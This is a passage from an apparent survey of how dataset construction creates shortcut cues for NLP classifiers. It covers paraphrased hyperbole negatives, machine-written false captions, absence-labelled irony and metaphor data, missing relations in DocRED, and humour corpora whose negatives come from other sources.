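| Qualitative | 306 | 87 | .407 | .278 | .527 | .44 |
| Quantitative | 43 | 21 | .615 | .576 | .590 | .66 |

Flagging every sentence would get a higher F1 than any of the models on the quantitative group and nearly match the best one on the extreme-case group, so accuracy is more informative here. The precision and recall of the model with paraphrases imply an accuracy of about .71 on extreme-case sentences. Flagging everything would get .52, so the model had learned something about them. Its accuracy is also about .71 on qualitative sentences, but flagging nothing would get .72. On quantitative sentences its accuracy is about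 .50, no better than guessing. Plain BERT's low scores in the first two groups partly reflect unstable training. Its F1 on extreme-case sentences had a standard deviation of .340 across only three runs.

Many of the quantitative errors occurred because the model labeled every sentence of the form "X is as Y as Z" hyperbolic. Biddle and colleagues examined these decisions with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by removing words from a sentence and recording how the classifier's output changes. The most influential items were the first word of the sentence and "is", "as", "is as" and "as a".

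Literal paraphrases may teach BERT to identify hyperbole by the word "as". One crowd worker rewrote "He's as mad as a hippo with a hernia" as "He's very mad", which removes the comparison. If most paraphrases drop such comparisons, the word separates hyperboles from paraphrases, and the triplet loss rewards BERT for using it.

The LIME weights support only part of this explanation, because they show that the model relied on "as" but not where it learned to. Biddle and colleagues also point out that many hyperboles in the training data have this form, which could be enough to teach the model that reliance if few of the same-word sentences have it. Plain BERT never saw a paraphrase, yet it had almost the same precision and recall on the quantitative group (.463 and .775, against .492 and .750). The paraphrases therefore seem unnecessary for the error, though they may have strengthened it. Retraining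 the model with the comparisons removed from the triplets but kept among the labelled hyperboles would help settle the question, but the paper does not report this ablation.

Biddle and colleagues offer a broader hypothesis for why the gains on HYPO did not carry over to the qualitative and quantitative groups. Some hyperboles need only a small cut, as when "what an absolute idiot" becomes "what an idiot", and the pair then differs only by the word that makes the statement extreme. But a worker might paraphrase "my heart is as heavy as the world" as "i am sad" (their illustration, not a pair from HYPO). The hyperbole compares the weight of a heart with that of something impossibly heavy, while the paraphrase doesn't mention weight or compare anything. A model could learn from this pair that one sentence is longer or contains a metaphor, but not that the claimed weight is excessive.

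This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. Adding paraphrases raised average F1 above plain BERT's on all four test sets, including the qualitative group, where the hypothesis predicts worse performance. HyperProbe's artificial sentences also differ from HYPO's in style, which could lower scores for any model. Biddle (2022) repeats the diagnosis in *Computational Understanding of Figurative Language on Social Media* and calls biases in the annotation scheme a likely roadblock to better detectors.

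### When a model writes the negatives

Language models write paraphrases faster and more cheaply than people do, so a developer may be tempted to collect hyperboles written by people and have a model write all the negatives. The detector could then learn to recognize machine-written text. Research on image captions offers the clearest evidence of this problem. In a common test, a model has to choose the true one of two captions for a picture. A person wrote the true caption, and a program edited it to make the false one.

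Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that many of these false captions were absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse". They scored the captions with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. On nine of ten existing tasks, picking the better-scoring caption beat the best versions of CLIP, a widely used model for matching text to images.

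For their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, the researchers used ChatGPT to write fluent and sensible false captions. People then removed any that happened to be true of the picture. Finally, the researchers calculated how much each of the two text scorers preferred the true caption in every pair. They discarded pairs until each one in which the scorers favoured the true caption was matched by another in which they favoured the false one by a similar amount. Both scorers' accuracy fell to about 50%.

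The change also reduced the measured benefit of one training method. A CLIP model trained on false captions made by rule-based word replacement scored 94.5% on a test with the same kind of negatives, compared with 77.1% after ordinary training. On SugarCrepe's replaced-word captions, the two models scored 88.3% and 84.8%. Most of the gain on the first test had come from recognizing how the false captions were made.

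Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, showed that SugarCrepe still had usable artifacts. A captioning model that saw only the text chose correctly 82.4% of the time on average, while CLIP, which also saw the picture, chose correctly 72.9% of the time. One cue was length, because a caption gets longer when ChatGPT makes it false by adding an object or attribute. A language model that picked the caption with the higher total probability, which favours shorter text, was right on 92% of the pairs with an added object and 94% of those with an added attribute. When Udandarao and colleagues divided its scores by caption length, its accuracy dropped to 16% and 52%.

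The balancing worked only against the models used for it. The grammar checker from the original filter scored 53%, but two related text models scored about 68% and an unrelated one nearly 80%. Removing every pair that one classifier can guess does not ensure that other classifiers will fail too. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both classes from one source instead, with either people or a model writing everything.

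When one source writes the examples for every label, classifiers can't use authorship as a cue, but the source can still write differently for each label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote the second sentence for all three labels (follows, contradicts or neither). BERT classifiers given only the second sentence predicted the right label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written data.

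The models often reused the same phrases. To contradict a description of an activity, GPT-4 often wrote that the people were "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated. Mistral often used "sitting on a bench". With only ten words as features, a simple classifier scored above 60% on each machine-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Some of the words that revealed the label came from the examples in the prompt, so rotating those examples should help.

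Checking the labels would have missed this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels they sampled from GPT-4's data and 92.7% of those from SNLI, so the dataset with slightly better labels had the stronger artifact. They deliberately studied unfiltered output, and filtering might have lowered the scores. The models were also older than those a developer would use now, and newer ones may have different routines. A developer can check by training a classifier on the new negatives and seeing which words it relies on.

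### Machine-written paraphrases of metaphors

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, used literal paraphrases to test whether language models understand metaphors or rely on surface features. They took five datasets in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, had the language model Command R+ rewrite every metaphorical sentence literally, and kept the labels the same. If metaphor makes the task harder, models should do better on the literal versions.

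Full paraphrases were harder for the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose accuracy fell on all five datasets, by between 0.8 and 7.5 percentage points. Several smaller models improved on one of the datasets. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that performance depends more on shared wording and sentence length than on metaphor. In most of the original datasets, people had created the pairs by replacing a few words, which left the two sentences almost identical. Full paraphrases removed that similarity. In one dataset, the average number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other rose from 12 to 35, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.6%.

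The paraphrases also contained mistakes, and the researchers did not check them all by hand before the test. "Her mind is a steel trap" became "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", which replaces one metaphor with another. In another pair, a woman who had been Chanel's "muse" became someone who "worked as a model". This paraphrase is literal, but it no longer implies that she was a muse, so the old label is wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore combines the effects of less shared wording, leftover metaphors and incorrect labels. The study is weak evidence about how models understand metaphor and better evidence about how much changes when a model paraphrases freely.

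The two mistakes in writing literal negatives need separate checks. One reviewer can compare the paraphrase with the original to see whether the meaning survived. Another should read the paraphrase alone and judge whether it still has the target label. The "sharp" sentence could pass the first check and fail the second, and the "model" sentence would do the opposite.

### Edit size, rewriting both classes and the number of writers

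Small edits keep topic, length and grammar nearly constant but concentrate the difference in a few words. If writers keep making the same substitutions, a classifier can predict the label from those words, as in the sarcasm data that models classified with 95% accuracy. Large edits spread the difference over length, style and content. HYPO's builders favoured small edits, but the dataset still includes large ones such as "He's very mad".

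Dataset builders can reasonably ask writers to remove the exaggeration but keep the scale. "He's as mad as a hippo with a hernia" and "He's very mad" both express how angry he is, but "He's upset about something" does not. If a paraphrase has to drop a whole construction, such as "as ... as", the builder can add ordinary sentences that use it to the negative class, such as "He's as tall as his brother". Otherwise, a classifier can still use "as" as a cue for exaggeration, however well each paraphrase preserves the meaning.

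When some positives are rewritten too, traces of rewriting no longer appear only in the negatives. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) tests this idea on captions. If every edited caption in training is false, a model can succeed by treating any edit as an error, so the paper adds edits that preserve the meaning. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is false but "chestnut grass" is acceptable. One model that other researchers had trained on false edits ranked the original caption above the false one 87.6% of the time, but ranked both true captions above the false one only 48.9% of the time.

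Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP with both kinds of edit. On captions with replaced words, the model ranked both true captions above the false one for 58.0% of pictures, up from 55.7% with training on false edits alone. It ranked the false caption between the two true ones for 16.9% of pictures, down from 21.0%. These gains are modest, and accuracy on the usual two-caption test fell from 73.9% to 69.0%, perhaps partly because the model could no longer use the shortcut.

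The rewritten positives need to resemble the rewritten negatives. In one earlier model, adding freely worded true captions to the training data lowered accuracy on captions with swapped words from 61.6% to 45.4%. Tolerance for harmless swaps also did not extend to harmless replacements. SugarCrepe++, a test set described in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), applies the same idea to evaluation. It gives each picture a second true caption and requires a model to rank both above the false one, so differences in wording alone are not enough to identify the false caption.

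The equivalent in a hyperbole dataset is to paraphrase "Her morning jog turned into a marathon" twice, once literally, as a long run, and once as "Her morning run became a marathon", which keeps the exaggeration. Kong and colleagues did something similar when they had people turn the plain versions of their Chinese hyperboles back into exaggerations. Nobody has yet measured whether this makes a hyperbole detector rely less on the traces of paraphrasing.

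Using several writers per sentence makes it less likely that one person's habits predict the label. Keeping two or three versions, including a small edit and a freer one, also preserves variety that is lost when the builder keeps only one. Adding writers can't remove a habit they all share, such as replacing an exaggerated quantity with "a lot of", and several copies of one language model have much the same habits. Each writer should contribute to both classes, and the dataset should record who or what wrote each sentence. The builder can then put different writers in the training and test sets, keep all versions of a sentence in the same set, and measure how much accuracy drops on new writers.

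## Labelling by absence, with unannotated features and unchecked positives

Paraphrasing requires someone to write every negative. It takes less work to label a collection of texts for one property and count every text without the label as a negative. The positives and negatives can then come from the same source. But a label such as "not ironic" records only one decision about a text, which leads to two problems.

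The tweet from the irony corpus, "Look for the girl with the broken smile", can illustrate both an unannotated feature and an unchecked positive. It is a sound negative for an irony detector, but its metaphor is unannotated. If metaphors are rarer or more common among such negatives than among ironic tweets, the detector can use metaphor as a cue. The dataset builder therefore needs to know how common metaphors are in each class, but need not remove the tweet because it contains one. If someone reuses the tweet as a negative for a metaphor detector, it becomes an unchecked positive, and its label needs correcting.

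### How the irony corpus got its non-ironic tweets

Van Hee and colleagues searched Twitter for the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm and #not in December 2014 and the first days of January 2015. They collected 3,000 English tweets from 2,676 users, and three linguistics students each labelled a third of them. On a trial set of 100 tweets, agreement between annotators reached a kappa of .72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The students judged 2,396 tweets ironic and 604 not ironic, so a fifth of the collected tweets became negatives.

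To balance the classes, the organisers added 1,792 tweets that the same users had written in the same period. None had an irony hashtag, and the organisers removed any ironic ones by hand. These ordinary tweets make up three quarters of the negative class, and the rest are non-ironic tweets that the hashtag search returned. Taking the added tweets from the same users makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising particular writers, but it does not control for tone. People who add #sarcasm to a tweet may also exaggerate more in it, and the corpus has no hyperbole labels, so this cannot be checked from its labels.

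The organisers deleted the irony hashtags before releasing the data, which may have changed what some tweets mean. One of their non-ironic examples ends "have got school now #not happy". If they removed the whole hashtag, this sincere complaint now ends "have got school now happy", which looks ironic.

Their definition of "non-ironic" also covers tweets without enough context to be sure. One example they give is "Is Obamacare Slowing Health Care Spending? #NOT", which the writer may well have meant ironically. The label therefore means only that the annotators could not establish irony, not that the writer was sincere.

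Missing context also affected the positives. The organisers removed tweets from the test set if readers would need more context to see the irony, which reduced the set from 958 tweets to 784. The original test set was balanced, so it had about 479 tweets of each kind. Katsios and colleagues report that 311 ironic and 473 non-ironic tweets remained, so the cleaning removed about a third of the ironic tweets and almost none of the others. The organisers describe no such cleaning for the training set, so many of its ironic tweets probably look sincere without their hashtags. A classifier can fit those only by memorising them or by using some cue other than irony.

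### When another figure of speech predicts the label

*A Match Made in Heaven* gives the counts that the irony corpus lacks, but for a different pair of figures of speech. Its four annotators added the metaphor labels described earlier and also labelled two metaphor datasets for hyperbole, so that one model could train on both tasks. Each sentence had a single annotator, and in an agreement check the four had a kappa of .67.

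An earlier section worked out the F1 of a rule that detects only metaphor and calls every metaphorical sentence a hyperbole. The rule's accuracy is easier to compare across datasets. Let p be the share of positives with a metaphor and q the share of negatives with one. The rule is right about a share p of the positives and a share 1 − q of the negatives. If the classes are the same size, its accuracy is the average of the two:

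accuracy = [p + (1 − q)] / 2 = (1 + p − q) / 2

Accuracy depends only on the difference between p and q. A feature that occurs in 70% of both classes gives an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, and so does a feature that occurs in neither.

In HYPO, p is .726 and q is .151, so the rule's accuracy is (1 + .726 − .151) / 2, or 78.8%. The best model that Troiano and colleagues trained on the same two classes reached 72%. For equal classes, the rule's F1 is 2p / (1 + p + q), or .77.

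The table applies the formula to all four datasets. HYPO-L is the set of hyperboles and non-hyperboles that Zhang and Wan labelled for the MOVER project. Its two classes differ in size, so its figure is the average of the accuracies on each class. In the two metaphor datasets, LCC and TroFi, the roles are reversed, and the rule detects hyperbole to predict metaphor.

| Dataset | Target label | Feature the rule detects | Positives with it | Negatives with it | (1 + p − q) / 2 |
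|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO | hyperbole | metaphor | 515 of 709 (72.6%) | 107 of 709 (15.1%) | 78.8% |
| HYPO-L | hyperbole | metaphor | 237 of 1,007 (23.5%) | 19 of 2,219 (0.9%) | 61.3% |
| LCC | metaphor | hyperbole | 615 of 3,802 (16.2%) | 144 of 3,740 (3.9%) | 56.2% |
| TroFi | metaphor | hyperbole | 209 of 1,919 (10.9%) | 235 of 1,919 (12.2%) | 49.3% |

Hyperbole is a weak cue for metaphor in LCC, whose negatives are labelled by absence, and is not a cue in TroFi. TroFi collects literal and metaphorical uses of the same verbs, so its negatives contain the same verbs as its metaphors. Hyperbole is slightly more common in these negatives than in the metaphors, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

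The counts suggest that paraphrasing can strengthen a cue, in this case metaphor, that absence labelling would leave weak. When the crowd workers toned down HYPO's exaggerations, they usually removed the metaphor as well, because one word often carried both. The share of metaphors therefore fell from 72.6% in the hyperboles to 15.1% in the paraphrases, although the meaning stayed the same. Absence labelling doesn't rewrite sentences, so the negatives keep the metaphors in their source, except those that were also hyperboles.

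Absence labelling can still be risky, because some sources contain few metaphors. In the annotated LCC sentences, 47% of the non-hyperboles are metaphorical, though that figure depends on the sample, in which half of the sentences are metaphors. If HYPO's hyperboles had those non-hyperboles as negatives, the metaphor rule would be right 62.8% of the time. With HYPO-L's negatives, of which fewer than 1% are metaphorical, it would be right 85.9% of the time, more than with the paraphrases. HYPO-L has a lower figure than HYPO in the table only because far fewer of its hyperboles are metaphors. A dataset builder therefore can't infer the risk from the type of negative and has to count the feature in both classes.

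The rule has one advantage that no trained classifier would have, because it reads the metaphor labels that people supplied. A real model would have to detect the metaphors itself. If it recognises a share r of metaphors and wrongly flags a share f of other sentences, and makes these errors equally often in both classes, the rule's accuracy becomes

accuracy = ½ + ½ (r − f)(p − q)

*A Match Made in Heaven* reports a recall of .709 and a precision of .801 for RoBERTa trained to detect metaphors in HYPO. This implies that the model falsely flags about 14% of the sentences without metaphors. At this recall (r = .709) and false-alarm rate (f = .14), the accuracy of the metaphor rule drops from 78.8% to about 66%.

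This shortcut could therefore achieve at most 78.8%. RoBERTa's F1 for hyperbole on these sentences was .864, well above the .77 that perfect metaphor detection would give, so the model must have used other information too. That information could be exaggeration itself or other traces of the paraphrasing.

### How the HYPO-L negatives were made

For HYPO-L's 2,219 negatives, Zhang and Wan kept sentences that a hyperbole detector had flagged and two annotators had rejected. But *A Match Made in Heaven* calls these negatives paraphrases, and Katsios and colleagues count them as free of all figurative language.

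Zhang and Wan drew 5,000 of the flagged sentences at random, and the annotators agreed on 3,226 of them, including 1,007 hyperboles. (*A Match Made in Heaven* gives a total of 3,326, but its rows add up to 3,226.) In their comparison of datasets, they leave the paraphrase column empty for HYPO-L. The negatives have no hyperbolic partners and are absence-labelled.

The confusion may have started with the word "literal", which Zhang and Wan used for the negatives in HYPO-L, although nobody had checked them for metaphor, irony or any other figure. Katsios and colleagues then put these negatives in a shared pool of literal sentences, from which they drew negatives for detectors of all six figures. Any simile or ironic remark among the HYPO-L negatives could become an unchecked positive for one of those detectors.

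The later annotators found only 19 metaphors among HYPO-L's 2,219 negatives, which would suggest that metaphor causes little damage, but the count is suspiciously low. The same team found metaphors in 15% of HYPO's paraphrases, which crowd workers had written to be plainer. HYPO-L's negatives are sentences that a detector had wrongly flagged as exaggerations, so one would expect metaphors to be at least as common there. Perhaps the annotators marked only striking metaphors in HYPO-L, but this can't be determined from the published data because each sentence had a single annotator.

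The wrong description also affects how people read scores. In *A Match Made in Heaven*, RoBERTa trained only on hyperbole labels had an F1 of .864 on HYPO and .667 on HYPO-L. The two datasets differ in the type of negative, the source of the hyperboles and the class ratio, but a reader who thinks both pair hyperboles with paraphrases might conclude that HYPO-L just has more difficult sentences of the same kind. The class ratio alone explains about a third of the gap, since with equal classes and the same error rates, the F1 on HYPO-L would be about .73. Most of the rest comes from missed hyperboles. RoBERTa found 65% of the hyperboles in HYPO-L, compared with 85% in HYPO, while its false alarm rates were close (about 13% and 11%).

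Requiring both annotators to agree makes unchecked positives less likely. If each annotator independently misses one hyperbole in five, both will miss only one in 25. Real annotators tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the actual benefit is smaller. The requirement also made Zhang and Wan discard 1,774 sentences, over a third of their sample. Those were the borderline cases, and a detector will still have to classify cases like them in use.

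### Positives that nobody marked

Katsios and colleagues found likely unchecked positives among the test sentences on which their detectors disagreed with the human labels. One sentence labelled literal was "She said he was very nice and he beamed a smile at her". Their combined detector for six figures of speech classed it as a metaphor, while the detector trained only on metaphor classed it as literal. Both detectors flagged "The guests showered rice on the couple" as metaphorical, though it was also labelled literal. Another sentence labelled literal contained "they went ghost on me", which the combined detector classed as an idiom.

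Katsios and colleagues conclude that most of the combined detector's errors came from inaccurate or incomplete annotation. They give no count, and some of their examples suggest that the detector was at fault. "The leaves clog our drains in the Fall" is plainly literal, so the detector was wrong to call it a metaphor. "Stupidity was as important as intelligence, and as difficult to attain" compares two things by degree, and many readers would not call that a simile.

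Examining disagreements also reveals only some of the errors. If the annotator and the detector both miss a metaphor, they agree, and nobody rechecks the sentence. A detector trained on data with the same gaps is likely to miss the same kinds of metaphor.

Merging datasets can create unchecked positives even when annotators make no mistakes. In FLUTE, each figurative sentence has exactly one label, such as metaphor or idiom. When Katsios and colleagues tested their metaphor detector on FLUTE, they counted its similes, idioms and sarcastic sentences as "not metaphor". But many idioms, such as "grasping at straws", are metaphors. The detector had also been trained to treat idioms as metaphors, since 11,330 of its 15,056 positive training examples came from PIE-English, a corpus in which every figurative sentence contains an idiom. Its weighted F1 was .92 on PIE-English and .76 on FLUTE. The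 paper does not break down the errors, so the share that comes from relabelled idioms is unknown.

### What a classifier learns when some positives are unmarked

How unchecked positives affect a classifier depends on which positives the annotators missed. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, analysed the simplest case, in which annotators miss positives at random. Their training set contains marked examples, which are all positive, and unmarked examples, which may be positive or negative.

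A text can be marked only if it is positive. The probability that a text x is marked is therefore the probability that it is positive, times the probability that an annotator marks it if it is:

P(marked | x) = P(positive | x) × P(marked | positive, x)

Elkan and Noto assume that the last term is the same for every positive, whatever the text looks like. If c is this constant, then

P(marked | x) = c × P(positive | x)

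A classifier that treats every unmarked text as negative learns the probability that a text is marked. Dividing its output by c, the probability that a positive text is marked, gives the probability that the text is positive.

Suppose annotators marked 60% of the hyperboles in a collection, so c is .6. A sentence with a .9 probability of being hyperbolic gets an output of .6 × .9, or .54, but one with a .7 probability gets .42, which is below the usual cutoff of .5. The classifier therefore flags only sentences whose true probability is above .5/.6, or about .83. No output can exceed c, so if annotators had marked fewer than half of the hyperboles, an ideal classifier would never flag anything. Lowering the cutoff to .5c, here .3, corrects this. The ranking of the sentences does not change, because the classifier multiplies every probability by the same number.

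The same quantities tell a dataset builder which negatives to recheck. If a classifier gives an unmarked text an output of g, the probability that the text is actually positive is

P(positive | unmarked, x) = [(1 − c) / c] × [g / (1 − g)]

An unmarked sentence with an output of .54 has a probability of (.4/.6) × (.54/.46), or .78, of being a hyperbole. Someone who reads such sentences first should find that about four in five are hyperboles. Elkan and Noto also use this probability in training. They duplicate each unmarked example, then count one copy as positive with a weight equal to the probability and the other as negative with the remaining weight.

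In practice nobody knows c, so Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the classifier's outputs on marked examples held back from training. In a demonstration with artificial data, they marked 20% of the positives and estimated c at .193 from just 20 marked examples. The derivation assumes that every marked example is certain to be positive given its features. That is doubtful for hyperbole, because "It took ages to build the castle" could be literally true. If c is .6 and the marked sentences have an average true probability of .8 of being hyperbole, the estimate will be .8 × .6 = .48, and the corrected probabilities will be too high.

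The method also depends on how the data was collected. If annotators mark hyperboles within one random sample, dividing the share of sentences they marked by c gives the true share of hyperboles. With 3% of sentences marked and c at .6, the true share is 5%. If the hyperboles and the unmarked sentences come from different sources, as when a builder combines HYPO's hyperboles with unread text, this calculation can't recover the true share.

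Elkan and Noto's real data consisted of 2,453 records of proteins that belong to a specialised database and 4,906 records that they drew at random from a general one. Manual checks showed that 348 of the random records, or 7%, also belonged in the specialised database. Using all the random records as negatives would have mislabelled those 348.

The assumption of random marking is unlikely to hold for figurative language. Annotators notice "I've told you a million times" more easily than a worn exaggeration such as "I'm starving". Suppose they mark 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. A sentence of the second kind that is certainly hyperbolic then gets an output of .3, and the classifier learns to reject it. Dividing by one average c does not correct this. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses this harder case and reports that existing methods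 either estimate the chance of being marked for each positive separately or make restrictive assumptions about how the marking works. A low output can mean that such texts are rarely positive or that annotators rarely mark them, and the marks alone don't distinguish the two.

### Missing relations in DocRED

Figurative-language datasets offer examples of unchecked positives but few measurements. The clearest measurements come from relation extraction, the task of finding which facts a text states about the people, places and things in it. DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia passages for this task, labels pairs of entities in a passage with any of 96 relations that hold between them, such as "producer" or "date of birth", and treats every unlabelled pair as "no relation".

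An average passage in DocRED has almost 400 entity pairs, too many for annotators to check one by one. DocRED therefore gave annotators a list of suggested relations, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from a trained model. Annotators removed wrong suggestions and could add missing relations. Every pair with no relation from Wikidata, the model or an annotator became a negative.

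In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) had two experts relabel 96 of these passages from scratch, which took about half an hour per passage. DocRED listed 1,214 relations in them. After the experts resolved their disagreements, and with DocRED's own relations included, the total was 3,308, so DocRED had missed 63%. The original annotators had added only 47 relations to the suggested ones, mostly easy ones near the start of a passage. Looking for missing relations means checking every pair, which is the work the suggestions were supposed to save.

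*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) relabelled far more of the dataset by a different method. Three newer models suggested relations in 4,053 passages, two annotators checked each suggestion, and a third resolved conflicts. The researchers repeated the process for the 1,000 passages used for evaluation, where the average number of relations per passage rose from 12.3 to 34.7. By this count, DocRED had missed 65% of the relations in those passages, or 56% excluding those added by logical rules, such as listing A as B's sibling if B is listed as A's.

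The two teams' totals are similar, but the teams disagreed on some relations. Tan and colleagues reviewed the experts' labels and judged 293 of 2,057 added relations to be wrong. In one passage, the experts had read the years that pupils spent at a school as their dates of birth and death. Even if all 293 are errors, DocRED still lacked about 59% of the relations in those passages. Tan and colleagues' method also has a weakness, because a relation that none of their models suggested could be added only through the rules.

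Unchecked positives in a test set make precision look too low and recall too high. Huang and colleagues scored the same models on the same 96 passages with the old and new labels. For one model, ATLOP, precision rose from .663 to .903 because many predictions that the old labels counted as wrong were correct. Its recall fell from .591 to .295 because the new labels included many more relations to find.

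To see the effect on training, Tan and colleagues trained the same model once on the old labels and once on the new ones, then tested both versions on the new labels. They also tried training with only a random subset of the negatives.

| Training labels | Share of negatives used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all | .921 | .321 | .476 |
| Original | 10% | .780 | .520 | .624 |
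| Relabelled | all | .898 | .694 | .783 |
| Relabelled | 70% | .836 | .751 | .791 |

With the original labels, the model found less than a third of the relations. Relabelling more than doubled its recall and hardly reduced its precision. Using only 10% of the original negatives also helped, and the formula from Elkan and Noto may explain why. If 35% of the true relations are marked, c is .35. Discarding nine tenths of the unmarked pairs also discards nine tenths of the unmarked relations, which raises c to about .85. But the model is then trained on fewer genuine negatives, so its precision falls. With the relabelled data, there is much less to gain from discarding negatives.

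Tan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on Re-TACRED, a dataset in which each example is a sentence with one pair of entities. They changed 30% of the positive labels to "no relation" in the training, development and test sets, and F1 fell from .909 to .685. When they left out all the "no relation" examples, so that the model only had to choose which relation held, F1 barely changed (.968 and .965). The model could still tell apart the examples that kept their positive labels, so the drop in F1 came from the negatives.

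The first figure fell partly because the model was trained on worse data and partly because the test set was mislabelled. On the altered test set, even a perfect classifier would have a precision of about .70 and an F1 of about .82, because its correct answers on hidden positives would count as false positives. The original model would have an F1 of about .75 on this test set. Roughly 16 of the 22 points lost would therefore come from the test labels and 6 from training on worse data.

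DocRED's relations were not missing at random, which violates Elkan and Noto's assumption. Huang and colleagues called a relation popular if its type was among the 100 most used in Wikidata. DocRED contained 676 of the 1,615 popular relations in the relabelled passages (42%) and 538 of the 1,693 others (32%). It was also more likely to include relations between well-known entities. In a passage about the actor Michael Imperioli, DocRED lists him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order*, but not of the less well-known *Detroit 1-8-7* and *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions all four in similar ways.

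These differences make a single correction wrong for both groups. Overall, DocRED contains 37% of the relations. If a popular and an unpopular relation each have a true probability of .6, dividing the classifier's output by .37 gives about .69 for the popular one and .52 for the unpopular one. The uncorrected models had the same bias and were almost twice as likely to find a popular relation as an unpopular one.

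Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by taking as negatives only the suggestions that annotators had read and rejected, instead of every unmarked pair. The resulting model found more of the unpopular relations, and its recall depended less on how well known the entities were. HYPO-L's negatives were checked in the same way. Rejected suggestions share the drawback noted earlier for detector-flagged samples, because a classifier trained with no other negatives isn't trained on ordinary ones.

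## Taking negatives from a different source

The easiest way to get negatives is to take them from a different source. A researcher who wants to detect jokes can collect them from a joke website and use newspaper headlines as non-jokes, without rewriting or labelling any texts. But the classes then differ in every way that the sources differ. If the jokes are recent and informal and the headlines are old and carefully edited, then date, tone and punctuation all predict the label.

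Such a cue can be extremely strong. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a fake news corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. By the log-odds identity, its presence multiplies the odds that an article is real by about 2,500. Deleting the name is not enough, because no publisher appears in both classes. As Verma points out, we can't use such data to distinguish a rule that detects falsehood from one that detects publishers. Both rules give the same answers, and publishers are much easier to detect.

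### One-liners against headlines and proverbs

Humour researchers have long built datasets this way. Mihalcea and Strapparava (2006), in *Learning to Laugh (Automatically)*, collected 16,000 English one-liners from the web and compared them with four kinds of negatives: Reuters headlines, proverbs, commonsense statements written by volunteers, and sentences from the British National Corpus (BNC), a general collection of English. All the negatives were about as long as the jokes, and each BNC sentence was the closest match in wording to a particular one-liner.

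The table gives accuracies for two classifiers that use the words of a text, and for a rule based only on alliteration. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Negatives | Share with alliteration | Alliteration rule | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters headlines | 3.5% | 74.3% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Proverbs | 43.1% | 53.3% | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| Commonsense statements | 40.9% | 55.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
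| BNC sentences | 29.2% | 59.3% | 73.2% | 77.5% |

The one-liners are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the negatives. Headlines were by far the easiest to tell apart from one-liners, although Mihalcea and Strapparava had expected headlines and proverbs to be the hardest because both are short and meant to catch attention. More than a quarter of the one-liners contain the word "you", while one of the headlines is "Silver fixes at two-month high, but gold lags". A classifier can separate most headlines like that from one-liners by recognising financial news.

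The choice of negatives also affects what researchers conclude about humour. Alliteration, which occurs in 52% of the one-liners, looks like a strong sign of humour when the negatives are headlines but a very weak one when they are proverbs.

Mihalcea and Strapparava argued that the negatives had not biased their results, because their classifier was 79.2% accurate on a mixture of all four kinds, close to the BNC figure. But the same classifier was more accurate on three of the four kinds separately. Some cues that worked against headlines alone were probably less useful against the mixture, though each source may also have supplied fewer training examples. Later humour datasets also took their negatives from different sources, and Guo, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning for Personalized Humor Recognition*, warned that taking non-jokes from other ordinary text encourages shortcuts.

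### Jokes and serious questions in Portuguese

Gonçalo Oliveira, Clemêncio and Alves (2020), in *Corpora and Baselines for Humour Recognition in Portuguese*, took more care than most to avoid this. Their most varied corpus has 1,400 humorous texts. Half are one-line jokes, mostly in question-and-answer form, from a joke collection and a Facebook page. The other half are satirical headlines from *Inimigo Público*, the humour supplement of the newspaper *Público*.

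The negatives for the jokes were 700 serious questions with answers, half general-knowledge questions and half from a website that explained everyday things. The negatives for the satirical headlines were 350 real headlines from *Público* and 350 proverbs. Questions therefore make up about half of each class, and some of the real and satirical headlines come from the same newspaper.

Their best classifier reached an F1 of .75 on the test set using words alone, and .78 with added features such as ambiguity and slang. They warned that unavoidable differences in vocabulary might have helped the classifier. In their headline corpus, for example, 47 of the 49 headlines containing "Marcelo", the first name of Portugal's president, are satirical.

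Three years later, *What do Humor Classifiers Learn?* (Inácio, Gonçalo Oliveira and Wick-Pedro, 2023) trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on the same 2,800 texts. The model's F1 was .9964, or about two mistakes in 560 test texts. Researchers usually describe humour recognition as difficult and subjective, so the paper investigated how the model had done so well.

They used SHAP, which hides parts of a text to estimate how much each word or punctuation mark changes a prediction. They first applied it to a simpler classifier that counts words. The classifier's most important feature was a full stop at the end of the text, which made a prediction of humour less likely. Question marks and question words such as "qual" ("which") made it more likely.

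To study BERTimbau, a linguist examined 56 texts that a clustering program had picked to represent the corpus. All 29 texts that the model classified as non-humorous ended in a full stop, and in 27 of them the full stop supported that classification. Only 9 of the 25 texts classified as humorous contained a full stop. (These counts leave two of the 56 texts unaccounted for.) Question words supported a humorous classification in 12 of the 15 humorous texts that had them and counted against it in none of them.

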